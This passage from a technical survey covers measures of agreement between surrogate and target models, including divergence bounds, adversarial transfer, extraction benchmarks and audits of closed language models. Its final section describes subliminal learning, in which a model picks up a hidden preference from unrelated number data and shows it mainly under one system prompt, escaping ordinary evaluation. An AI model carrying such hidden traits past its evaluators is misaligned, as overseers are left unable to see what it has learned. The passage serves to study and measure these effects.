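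Logits can differ substantially even when probabilities are almost the same. If the target gives a class 0.001 and the surrogate gives it 0.00001, total variation hardly changes, but the logits differ by about 4.6. This sensitivity is useful for checking a near-exact copy but unhelpful when unlikely classes don't matter. As a compromise, distillation divides all logits by a *temperature* before computing the probabilities. Stanton and colleagues note that at very high temperatures, training to match these softened probabilities approximately minimises squared logit differences, with equal weight on every class. At moderate temperatures, more likely classes get more weight.

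*Surrogate churn*, a measure in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, falls between comparing probabilities and comparing labels. It divides each model's probabilities by that model's largest one, raises the results to a power α, and takes half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models. With α = 1, the two surrogates in the example score 0.475 and 0.039. With α = 100, they score 0.009 and 0.98, which is close to label disagreement.

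### When close probabilities guarantee the same label

Let Δ be the gap between the target's two highest class probabilities for an input. If the total variation distance between the target's and surrogate's predicted distributions for that input is less than Δ/2, both models have the same top label. *Fast-dLLM++* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, proves this for a different pair of distributions, and the same argument applies here.

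A single class is also a set of classes, so its probability can differ between the models by at most TV. The surrogate therefore gives class a at least f_a − TV. Any other class c has a target probability of at most f_a − Δ, so the surrogate gives it at most f_a − Δ + TV. Subtracting,

g_a − g_c ≥ Δ − 2·TV

If TV < Δ/2, the right-hand side is positive, so a is also the surrogate's top class. The threshold can't be any higher, because moving exactly Δ/2 of probability from the target's top class to its second class produces a tie.

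If a target returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the gap between its top two probabilities is 0.5, so any surrogate with a total variation distance of less than 0.25 from the target must agree on the label. If the target returns 0.51 and 0.49, the limit is only 0.01. A surrogate that returns 0.49 and 0.51 is 0.02 away, so its different label doesn't contradict the result.

A similar guarantee holds for averages. Suppose the average total variation over the input distribution is t, and choose any m greater than 0. When the labels differ, either the gap is below m or the total variation is at least m/2. By Markov's inequality, the second happens on at most 2t/m of the inputs, so

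label disagreement ≤ Pr(Δ < m) + 2t/m

If the average divergence t is 0.01 and the target's gap is at least 0.5 on 95% of inputs, the models disagree on at most 5% + 4%, or 9%, of inputs. Computing this bound requires the distribution of the target's gaps as well as the average divergence. Without that distribution, the models could disagree on every input even if the average divergence is tiny, because every input could lie next to the decision boundary.

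*Pinsker's inequality* extends these results to KL:

TV(f, g) ≤ √( KL(f‖g) / 2 )

*ThinkSafe* (2026) gives a short proof. Let A be the set of classes to which the target gives at least as much probability as the surrogate does. Write u for the target's total probability on A and v for the surrogate's, so that u − v = TV. Merging classes can only lower KL, so KL(f‖g) is at least the divergence between the two-outcome distributions (u, 1 − u) and (v, 1 − v):

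k(u) = u · log(u/v) + (1 − u) · log((1 − u)/(1 − v))

At u = v, both k and its slope are zero. Its second derivative is 1/(u(1 − u)), which is never less than 4 because u(1 − u) is at most ¼. Integrating twice from v to u gives k(u) ≥ 2(u − v)², so KL ≥ 2·TV². (If v is 0 or 1 and u differs from it, KL is infinite and the inequality holds trivially.)

Together, the two results imply that the labels must match whenever KL < Δ²/2. This limit is 0.125 for a gap of 0.5 and 0.0002 for a gap of 0.02. The condition holds for KL in either direction because total variation is symmetric. The bound on total variation is nearly exact for the surrogate that returns 0.49 and 0.51, where it gives 0.02. For the overconfident surrogate, it gives 0.89, although the true total variation is 0.48.

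Two models can agree on the top label without assigning similar probabilities. With ten classes, a target might give its top class a probability of 1, while a surrogate gives the same class 0.109 and each of the others 0.099. The labels match, but the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.89.

### Where labels and divergences give different answers

Mason-Williams and colleagues' experiments include a case close to this extreme. Some of their surrogates learned partly from true labels and partly from the dummy target, which gives every class the same probability. In the table, the weight is the share of the training objective that came from the real or dummy target, and each figure is an average of ten runs.

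| Data | Training | Label agreement with the target | Average JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Real target, weight 0.1 | 95.4% | 0.025 |
| House numbers | Dummy target, weight 0.1 | 95.8% | 0.053 |
| House numbers | Dummy target, weight 0.9 | 95.4% | 0.431 |
| Spoken words | True labels only | 85.6% | 0.085 |
| Spoken words | Dummy target, weight 0.1 | 87.5% | 0.120 |
| Spoken words | Dummy target, weight 0.5 | 86.7% | 0.274 |

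On spoken words, the networks trained with the dummy target match the real target's labels more often than those trained on true labels alone, but their probabilities are further from the target's, so ranking the surrogates by label agreement gives a different winner than ranking them by JS. On house numbers, two groups of surrogates each agree with the target on 95.4% of labels, but the average JS of one is 17 times that of the other.

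The training objective explains the 0.431 almost completely. With a weight of 0.9 on the dummy target, it trains a surrogate to give the true class a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19 and each of the other nine 0.09. If the target gives the true class a probability of 1, JS is then 0.432. These surrogates have learned which digit is most likely, but the objective is designed to keep that digit's probability low. They could replace the target in a system that uses only the predicted digit, but not in one that sends images with uncertain predictions to a person.

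Label agreement and divergence can also improve at different rates. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) compared separately trained networks for tabular data. Increasing the networks from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters reduced the JS between them by 41%, but reduced label disagreement by only about a fifth, from 7.5% to 5.9%. Someone who looked only at JS would overestimate the gain in label agreement.

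An early direct comparison of the measures was for a different task, predicting how well classifiers handle corrupted images. In *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023) calculated the disagreement between all 171 pairs of 19 image classifiers, on clean images and on images with fog, blur and other corruptions. For some corruptions, the disagreement on corrupted images rises linearly with the disagreement on clean ones, and roughly the same line relates the models' errors. In those cases, one can estimate a model's error on corrupted images without labels for them.

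Hellinger distance gave the most accurate estimates in 17 of the 22 cases where the line fitted well for every measure. On CIFAR-10 with fog, its average error was 0.70%, compared with 2.26% for top-label disagreement. But across all CIFAR-10 corruptions, including those where the line fitted poorly, top-label disagreement had the lowest median error, at 8.05% against 10.15% for Hellinger. These figures are not fully comparable, because Schirmer and colleagues define a separate kind of error for each measure. The Hellinger results are about predicting a model's Hellinger distance from the true label, not its accuracy.

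The divergences had a clearer advantage in telling corrupted images from clean ones. At the strongest level of corruption on CIFAR-10, a random corrupted image had a higher Hellinger disagreement than a random clean one 83.5% of the time, compared with 79.5% for top-label disagreement. A symmetric version of KL was the best detector on CIFAR-100 but had the highest median error in the other task on CIFAR-10. These results support using probabilities when they are available, but they don't show that one divergence is best overall.

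Later work on compressed language models studied how divergences relate to changed answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that KL correlates well with *flips*, the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and recommended reporting both. Flips exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, so they are not identical to label disagreement. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) fitted the relationship across nine families of compression methods and found that the flip rate was about equal to total variation and followed a power law in KL.

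That rule of thumb probably depends on compression making small, fairly random changes to a model. It fails for the surrogates trained with the dummy target at weight 0.9. Their total variation distance from a fully confident target would be about 0.81, but they disagree with the real target on only 4.6% of labels.

### Comparing how the models respond to changes

All the measures so far compare outputs on fixed inputs. Even if two models agree on those inputs, their outputs can still change differently when an input changes, which matters for explanations and attacks.

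A *gradient* describes how a model's score for a class changes with a tiny change in each input value. One way to compare two gradients is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the weight vector. The linear surrogate with zero weights outside the data subspace matched its target on all natural inputs, yet the cosine similarity of their weight vectors was only 0.113, because the vectors differed in directions in which natural inputs never vary.

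The version in Klabunde and colleagues' survey compares the absolute values of the gradients, averaged over inputs and classes. This discards whether a brighter pixel makes "cat" more or less likely, and it gives unrelated models a high score. If the entries of two gradients are independent and normally distributed around zero, the cosine similarity of their absolute values is about 2/π, or 0.64, when there are many pixels. A result of 0.7 would be only slightly better than chance. Keeping the signs avoids this problem.

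Two models can have matching gradients and still assign different labels. If a surrogate's logit for "cat" is always 5 higher than the target's, and its other logits are the same, all the logit gradients are identical, but the surrogate will label far more images "cat". Evaluations that measure gradient similarity should therefore measure label agreement too.

Comparing the models' responses to edited inputs doesn't require gradients. An evaluator makes a meaningful change to an input, such as covering part of a photograph or deleting a sentence, and checks whether both models react the same way. Suppose a target approves loans based on income, while a surrogate has learned to use the applicant's postcode. If high earners all live in certain postcodes, the two models approve the same people. But changing only the postcode can change the surrogate's decision, while the target's stays the same.

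The score should focus on edits that change the target's label. If only 5% of edits do, a surrogate that never changes its own label will still agree with the target on 95% of the edited inputs, provided it agreed on all the originals. It is more useful to measure how often the surrogate switches to the target's new label when the target switches. How often the target switches when the surrogate does is also worth reporting, because it exposes surrogates that react to irrelevant edits, as in the loan example.

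*ModelDiff*, another measure in the survey, uses adversarial examples as the edits. For each model, it calculates the cosine similarity between the outputs on the original and altered versions of each image, which gives a list with one number per image. The score is the cosine similarity between the two models' lists. It reflects how far each output moves but not which label it moves toward, so a change from "cat" to "dog" in one model can match a change from "cat" to "fox" in the other. None of the numbers can be negative, so unrelated models can score well above 0, and a result needs a control model for comparison.

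*Adversarial transfer* is the most direct measure for someone who wants to attack the target. The attacker makes adversarial examples on the surrogate and counts how many the target also misclassifies. The survey's two-way version tests each model on adversarial examples made on the other, starting only from inputs that both models classify correctly.

Adversarial examples can fail to transfer even when the surrogate's labels match the target's, because they depend on the direction in which a small step crosses the decision boundary. In the linear example, the small shift that changed the target's label had no effect on the surrogate, so an attacker couldn't have found it using the surrogate. The traffic-sign surrogate with the higher test score likewise produced far fewer successful attacks.

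Transfer rates depend on the attack as well as the surrogate. Large enough alterations will fool almost any model, and a weak attack may fail even on the surrogate. A study should therefore fix the size of the alteration and count success on the target only among examples that fooled the surrogate. Adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained models too, so a high rate alone is not evidence of copying.

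### Choosing a measure and getting the necessary access

The target's interface limits the choice of measure. In 2016, four of the five services that Tramèr and colleagues reviewed returned confidence scores along with the label. Some services return scores only for the top k classes. One can still compute a divergence by merging the other classes into one, but *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that merging can lower KL but never raise it, so a small value doesn't guarantee a small KL over all the classes.

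For total variation, the error is at most the smaller of the total probabilities that the target and the surrogate give to the merged classes. If the target's top five scores add up to 0.98, the computed value is too low by at most 0.02. Reconstructing the missing scores is harder than bounding this error. In *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026), a reconstruction of one language model's output from its top 256 scores still had a KL of 0.485 from the true distribution.

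The table lists the access needed to the target. Whoever runs the comparison is assumed to have the surrogate's weights.

| Purpose | Measure | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a model whose users see one answer | Label agreement | Label only |
| Replace a model that shows a short list of suggestions | Top-k overlap | Top-k classes, in any order |
| Preserve decisions based on probability thresholds | Total variation | Full probabilities; top-k scores give bounds |
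| Use the surrogate's probabilities as forecasts | KL with the target first, or squared probability difference | Full probabilities |
| Compare several models without a natural reference | JS or Hellinger | Full probabilities |
| Check a near-exact copy | Logit differences | Full, unrounded probabilities |
| Look for evidence of copying | Agreement where the target errs, compared with controls | Label only, plus the true labels |
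| Check whether both models rely on the same features | Responses to edited inputs | Label only; probabilities also reveal smaller reactions |
| Compare sensitivity to every input value | Gradient similarity | Weights, or many queries with full, unrounded probabilities |
| Judge a surrogate as a tool for attacks | Adversarial transfer from surrogate to target | Label only |
| Compare vulnerability in both directions | Two-way adversarial transfer | Weights, or many queries |

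## Measuring agreement between language models

A language model generates its reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software selects one and adds it to the text. The model is therefore a classifier with tens of thousands of classes that runs once per token.

Label agreement is harder to measure between language models because they can word the same answer differently, as in "Paris" and "The capital is Paris." If the software samples tokens at random, a model can also answer the same question differently each time, so even an exact copy can fall short of full agreement. Models sometimes refuse to answer, and many services return text without probabilities. The best way to compare two models depends on whether they answer multiple-choice questions, predict the next token of a fixed text, or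 write freely.

### Multiple choice

Agreement on multiple-choice questions is the closest equivalent to ordinary label agreement. We give both models the same questions, with the options in the same order, convert each response to one option, and count the matches. The method used to convert responses can affect the score more than the choice of surrogate does.

An evaluator can read a language model's answer to a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply, or by letting the model write its reply and extracting the option from the text. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the two methods gave different answers for Llama2-7b-Chat more than 60% of the time. If an evaluator used one method on this model and the other on an exact copy of it, the measured agreement would be below 40%.

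*Look at the Text* (2024) gives the accuracy of four models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, under both methods:

| Model | Written answer | First token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b-Inst | 50.8% | 30.2% | 20.6 points |
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 43.1% | 34.9% | 8.2 points |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 47.6% | 40.2% | 7.4 points |
| Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 | 53.6% | 53.2% | 0.4 points |

Gemma's two accuracies differ by 20.6 points, so the methods must give different answers on at least 20.6% of the questions. Mistral's accuracies are almost equal, but its answers could still differ between methods. These models are old, and newer ones may follow the requested format better, but reading a few hundred replies is still a worthwhile check.

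A third method computes the probability of each option's full text. This tends to favor short options, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. For example, an option with two tokens of probability 0.5 each scores 0.25 and loses to a single-token option with probability 0.3. After correcting for length, the two-token option wins by 0.5 to 0.3. Liu and colleagues correct for length on only two of their five multiple-choice tasks.

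Some replies contain no valid option, so Liu and colleagues kept only the 508 questions on which the target and all seven other models gave a valid one. Every model is therefore compared on the same questions, but which questions remain depends on which models are included. The target was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and three of the other seven models were surrogates extracted from it with 1,000 queries each.

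| Model | Origin | Same option as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Same family, not extracted | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Earlier family, same developer | 54.7% |
| QEDKS | Extracted | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Different developer | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Starting point of the surrogates | 27.8% |
| SODA | Extracted | 25.4% |
| SeqKD | Extracted | 25.2% |

An extracted model agrees with the target more often than a non-extracted one in only 2 of the 12 possible pairs. Two of the extracted models agree with the target less often than the model they started from. The two models with the highest agreement had already been trained to follow instructions, while the extracted models started from a model without that training, so the test probably measured skill at answering exam questions more than whether a model was extracted from the target.

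Agreement also depends on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede a question. Chlenski and colleagues tested models with different system prompts on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. A model's answers under another model's optimised prompt matched its answers under the original prompt 90.4% of the time on average, and 54.0% in the worst case. Two identical models with different system prompts could therefore disagree on a tenth of the questions, so a study should give both models the same prompt and preferably repeat the test with several prompts.

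### Confidence, and the sentences behind it

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, their June 2026 study, Chlenski and colleagues compared confidence instead of top labels. The yes-or-no questions came mainly from a dataset called BoolQ, and the models had to reply "true" or "false". The *log-odds* for a question x are

ℓ(x) = log P(true | x) − log P(false | x)

If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.3, the log-odds are log 2, or 0.69. Zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a negative value means "false" is more likely. Each probability is a sum over nine versions of the word, such as "true", "True" and "TRUE" with or without a leading space, because a model may split its probability among them.

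Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation, r², between two models' log-odds over 3,270 questions. It is 1 when one model's log-odds are an exact linear function of the other's, so differences in scale don't lower it. These differences are large. GPT-4.1's log-odds reach magnitudes above 30, while Llama 3-8B's stay below 10. However, a surrogate whose log-odds were always the target's with the sign reversed would also score 1, despite giving the opposite label from the target on every question, so r² should be reported together with label agreement.

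Chlenski and colleagues then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured the change:

Δℓᵢ(x) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without sentence i)

If deleting a sentence lowers the log-odds of "true" from 3.0 to 0.5, that sentence contributed 2.5 towards "true". Attribution fidelity is the r² between two models' lists of these contributions. The lists covered 27,516 sentences, including those in the question and the instructions.

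The eleven models were four Llama models, four Qwen 2.5 models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Across all 55 pairs, median agreement was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for sentence effects. Scores ranged from 0.097 to 0.956 for predictions and from 0.031 to 0.826 for sentence effects. Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B had the highest score on both measures.

Random variation explains little of the shortfall in agreement on sentence effects. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five more times and found that noise would have allowed agreement of at least 0.913 for any pair. They also shuffled one model's effects among sentences with the same role and position, drawn from prompts that had the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. Agreement after shuffling was 0.175, nearly all of it from deleting the question. On passage sentences alone, it was 0.017, compared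 with a real score of 0.404, so the models partly rely on the same evidence. They agree much less about single words, where the median was 0.168.

The 0.718 is harder to interpret because it mixes two groups of questions. Most models have high log-odds when the correct answer is "true" and low log-odds when it is "false". Suppose both models' log-odds average +3 in one group and −3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and that their confidence is unrelated within a group. If the groups are the same size, the overall correlation is 0.9 and r² is 0.81, even though the models agree only about the answers.

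For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, r² was 0.66 overall but only 0.42 among questions whose correct answer was "true" and 0.35 among the rest. The medians over all pairs follow the same pattern:

| Questions | Predictions | Sentence effects |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Both models right, "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 |
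| Both models right, "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Separating the answers hardly changes agreement on sentence effects, because each effect is a difference between two versions of the same question, so the gap between the groups cancels out. In the last two rows the order reverses, and the models agree more on sentence effects than on predictions. Part of that reversal comes from keeping only correct answers, which restricts each model's log-odds to one side of zero, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation. Still, the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 doesn't show that models agree more about answers than about reasons. It is safer to conclude that a sentence-effect score of 0.451 reflects a lot of disagreement about the evidence, whatever the prediction score.

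### Auditing a closed model through an open one

An auditor who can't inspect GPT-4o might study Llama 3-8B instead. The overall figure of 0.66 would support claims about which answer GPT-4o gives, but not the use of Llama to find questions on which GPT-4o is nearly undecided, because within each group most of the variation in GPT-4o's confidence is unrelated to Llama's.

Claims about why a model gave its answer need a separate test. For pairs of an open and a closed model, the median agreement on sentence effects was 0.404. (Three of the six "closed" models were large Llama models that the researchers could reach only through a service.) Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open surrogate for GPT-4o, and it was more reliable on some prompts than others. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, it identified GPT-4o's most influential passage sentence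 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for counting shared words. On the other prompts, it did so 47% of the time. An auditor can sort prompts this way without querying the closed model. Sorting by Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help.

Similar internals are also weak evidence of agreement. *Attention* weights describe how much a model draws on each part of the input. They were very similar across the open models, with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another's sentence effects.

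Testing a surrogate on all of BoolQ takes 30,786 queries to the closed model, one for each original prompt and one for each sentence deletion. These queries directly measure how each sentence affects the closed model, so the auditor doesn't need the surrogate to estimate those effects. The surrogate is useful for further prompts of the same kind and for studying internals, though the test supports the second use only indirectly.

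Chlenski and colleagues could not test the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't give users log-probabilities, so their results don't directly cover some of the models that auditors most want to understand. Repeated sampling is a poor substitute for log-probabilities because a hundred identical answers are consistent with both odds of a thousand to one and odds of about ten trillion to one (log-odds of 30). Counting how often a deletion changes the answer is feasible with text alone, but it misses effects too small to change the answer.

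Services that return probabilities may still omit the ones needed to compare models. Those in the study returned the 19 most likely tokens, so "false" could be missing when a model was nearly certain of "true". On BoolQ, this affected between 0.2% and 9.4% of the label scores, depending on the model. Replacing the missing log-odds with an extreme value lowered the open–closed median for sentence effects from 0.404 to 0.165, so the researchers excluded those cases, even though they were the ones where the closed models were most confident. A service's results can also change over time. Gemini gave identical results in all five repeats, but its sentence effects had a correlation of only 0.925 with those from two months earlier.

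### Next-token prediction on a fixed text

Next-token prediction needs no questions. It works as follows:

1. Choose documents that neither model saw in training, or at least that the surrogate did not.
2. At each position, give both models the same preceding text.
3. Compare their top tokens, or their full distributions with a divergence such as total variation.
4. Average over positions, and resample whole documents to get an interval.

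When both models predict each next token in the same fixed text, one disagreement doesn't affect the next. If two models choose the same top token at 95% of positions, and agreement at each position is independent of the others, they would write the same 100-token reply only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of the time. Agreement at 95% of positions may also overstate how similar the models are, because many tokens are easy to predict, such as "States" after "the United". Measuring the target's agreement with a control model of similar quality shows how much agreement to expect.

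The documents may not resemble what the surrogate writes in use. One alternative is to let the surrogate write the text and compare the models along it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, use this comparison to train surrogates:

(1/N) · Σ KL( g(· | y₁…yₙ₋₁) ‖ f(· | y₁…yₙ₋₁) )

Here y is the surrogate's text, and the sum runs over its N positions. The score measures how closely the surrogate matches the target in the contexts the surrogate typically produces. Different surrogates write different texts, so ranking them requires scoring them all on the same text.

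The models must also divide text into the same tokens. If one treats "unbelievable" as a single token and the other as three, their distributions can't be compared directly. For models from different families, Tang and colleagues compare only the tokens that appear in both vocabularies.

### Free text

Comparing free text requires a rule for deciding when two different replies count as alike. Before applying one, an evaluator should give both models the same prompts and length limit and, where possible, set them to always select the most likely token. The evaluator should count refusals separately because their wording is usually similar, so two models that often refuse could get a high similarity score without agreeing on anything else. If a prompt has a short correct answer, such as a number, the evaluator should extract that answer from each reply and measure label agreement. Other replies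 need a graded similarity function.

*BERTScore* is a common choice. A separate language model first turns every token of both replies into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. For each token of the surrogate's reply, we find the most similar token in the target's reply, measured by cosine similarity, and average the results to get P. Doing the same from the target's reply to the surrogate's gives R. The score is

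F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Even unrelated sentences get a high F1, so evaluators often rescale it to (F1 − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average F1 for unrelated sentences. If b is 0.83, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.41. A rescaled score of zero means that two sentences are only as similar as unrelated sentences are on average, and less similar pairs score below zero.

BERTScore can detect paraphrases, which exact matching can't. But a single wrong number barely changes the score, and similar length, tone and layout raise it. A high score is evidence of copying only if it clearly exceeds the scores of comparable models that never learned from the target. If the target's replies vary randomly, the similarity between two of its replies to the same prompt gives a useful upper reference point.

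### Capability and similarity in extracted models

The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues measures capability and similarity separately. The main experiment used six extraction methods to try to copy Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Capability is the average accuracy on six public tasks covering science, general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. Similarity is the average rescaled BERTScore between the surrogate's and the target's replies to 3,000 other prompts, most of them ordinary user requests.

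| Method | Accuracy, 1,000 queries | BERTScore, 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.12% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| SeqKD | 61.10% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.10% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| LoRD | 57.41% | – | 0.289 | – |
| GAD | 55.80% | – | 0.148 | – |

SeqKD and Model Leeching produce almost equally accurate surrogates, but their BERTScores are 0.337 and 0.073, respectively. SeqKD trains on the target's complete replies. Model Leeching trains only on the answer extracted from each reply, so its surrogate learns to answer without the target's phrasing. Its low BERTScore accurately reflects how its text differs from the target's, but is a poor measure of how often the surrogate and target reach the same conclusion.

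More queries did not bring the surrogates closer to the target. As the number of queries increased from 100 to 10,000, SeqKD's accuracy stayed near 60.6% while its BERTScore fell by more than half. Over the same range, the share of repeated four-token sequences in its replies rose from 12% to 46%, so repetition probably caused much of the drop in BERTScore.

Four quite different methods have nearly identical scores after 100 queries, probably because the starting model, a smaller Llama, already wrote much like the target. Liu and colleagues list no score for that starting model, so we can't tell from the 0.34 whether extraction made the surrogates more similar to the target. Each method also appears to have had only one training run per query budget, so the difference between 0.337 and 0.338 is meaningless.

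The BERTScore scale can give odd results. In a second set of experiments, with Qwen models, a SeqKD surrogate had an accuracy of 57.62% and a BERTScore of −0.019. The benchmark gives a pair of replies a score of 0 if exactly one of them is empty, so a surrogate that returned only empty replies would have scored slightly higher, provided the target always replied.

### Distilled models that improve without agreeing more

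*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* examines whether distilled language models improve by becoming more like their targets. The 2025 study distilled Qwen and Llama models with three methods and tested them on 19 tasks. It measured label agreement on final answers and compared the reasoning before them using *BLEU*, which scores how many short word sequences two texts share. A second measure of the reasoning, based on sentence meaning, ranked the results almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97.

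The smallest Qwen model gained the most. Its average accuracy on six mathematics tasks rose from 52.8% after ordinary training to up to 63.2% after distillation. But agreement sometimes stayed low. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school problems, a small Llama surrogate agreed with its target on 12.7% of answers before distillation and 14.0% after, while its accuracy rose from 12.4% to between 14.3% and 21.7%, depending on the method. Agreement was high on easier tasks and clearly increased, as on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, where the smallest Qwen model's agreement rose from 73.7% to 84.7%. Small models therefore have low agreement on hard tasks, though distillation usually raises it somewhat.

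The study also reports rank correlations between the surrogates' performance and their agreement with the target. These ranged from −0.63 to −0.09 on the mathematics tasks and from −0.32 to 0.21 on common-sense tasks, and most were not statistically significant. Correlations between performance and similarity of reasoning ranged from −0.25 to 0.01 on mathematics. The paper suggests that effective surrogates diverge from the target rather than imitate it.

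The correlation of −0.63 for MultiArith probably has a simpler explanation. "Performance" in these figures seems to mean the gain from distillation, as it does in the paper's discussion of model size. Small models gained most and agreed least with their targets, which is enough to produce a negative correlation even if imitation helped every model. If "performance" meant accuracy, the correlation would be positive. The targets were at least 92% accurate on MultiArith, and a surrogate's accuracy and agreement can differ by no more than the target's error rate, so more accurate surrogates must agree more.

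Two of the paper's examples show why reasoning and answers need separate scores. In one, the surrogate followed the target's steps but calculated 28 × 4 as 56 instead of 112, so its text was very similar to the target's but its answer was wrong. In the other, the surrogate reached the correct answer by entirely different steps.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A surrogate can also pick up behaviour that never appears in its training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which experimenters instruct the target to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard replies that contain anything but numbers and train the surrogate on the rest, without the instruction. The surrogate then names cats as its favourite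 animal far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the target and surrogate shared a base model, but not when they started from different weights.

A short calculation shows why a common starting point helps. Let both models start from weights θ, and let the target's preference come from a small change δ. If J describes how the outputs on the number prompts change with each weight, the two models' outputs differ by about Jδ. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the surrogate's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap of this step with δ is

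δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the surrogate away from the target's change, whatever the prompts are about, and the same weights also determine the answers about animals. If the surrogate starts from different weights, it has a different J and the guarantee no longer holds.

Later work shows that a surrogate can pick up a target's preference without sharing its base model. Tang and colleagues trained small Pythia models on number lists and compared them with controls that learned from an unbiased model. When target and surrogate were the same model, 97% of surrogates favoured the target's preferred animal more than every control did, with a median increase in its probability of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different initial weights and a different order of training data, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. When surrogates learned from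 the target's full probabilities, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its weights, because the effect disappeared when they trained every weight. Tang and colleagues, however, found the effect even when they trained all the weights. It is also unclear what the surrogate acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with a target that loves owls can't distinguish a liking for owls from a general tendency to mention them.

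For fidelity, the most important result is how strongly the trait depends on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen surrogate on numbers from a target that loved wolves, with a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. They then asked about animals under three system prompts:

| System prompt in the test | Replies that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, as in training | 97.9% |
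| None | 13.0% |
| Qwen's own default | 0.9% |

Before training, the figure was 8.9%. An evaluator who used only the default prompt would have concluded that the surrogate had not learned the preference.

Agreement on one kind of prompt is weak evidence of agreement on another, even when the training data contained nothing about the second kind. Pooling the prompts doesn't solve this, because a rare kind of prompt barely affects the overall score. Averaging over tokens can hide a trait in the same way. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that in replies from a biased target, five tokens per reply accounted for about 70% of the total difference in likelihood between biased and neutral instructions. An evaluator should choose the prompt types and system prompts in advance, include those used to train the surrogate if they are known, and report a separate score for each.
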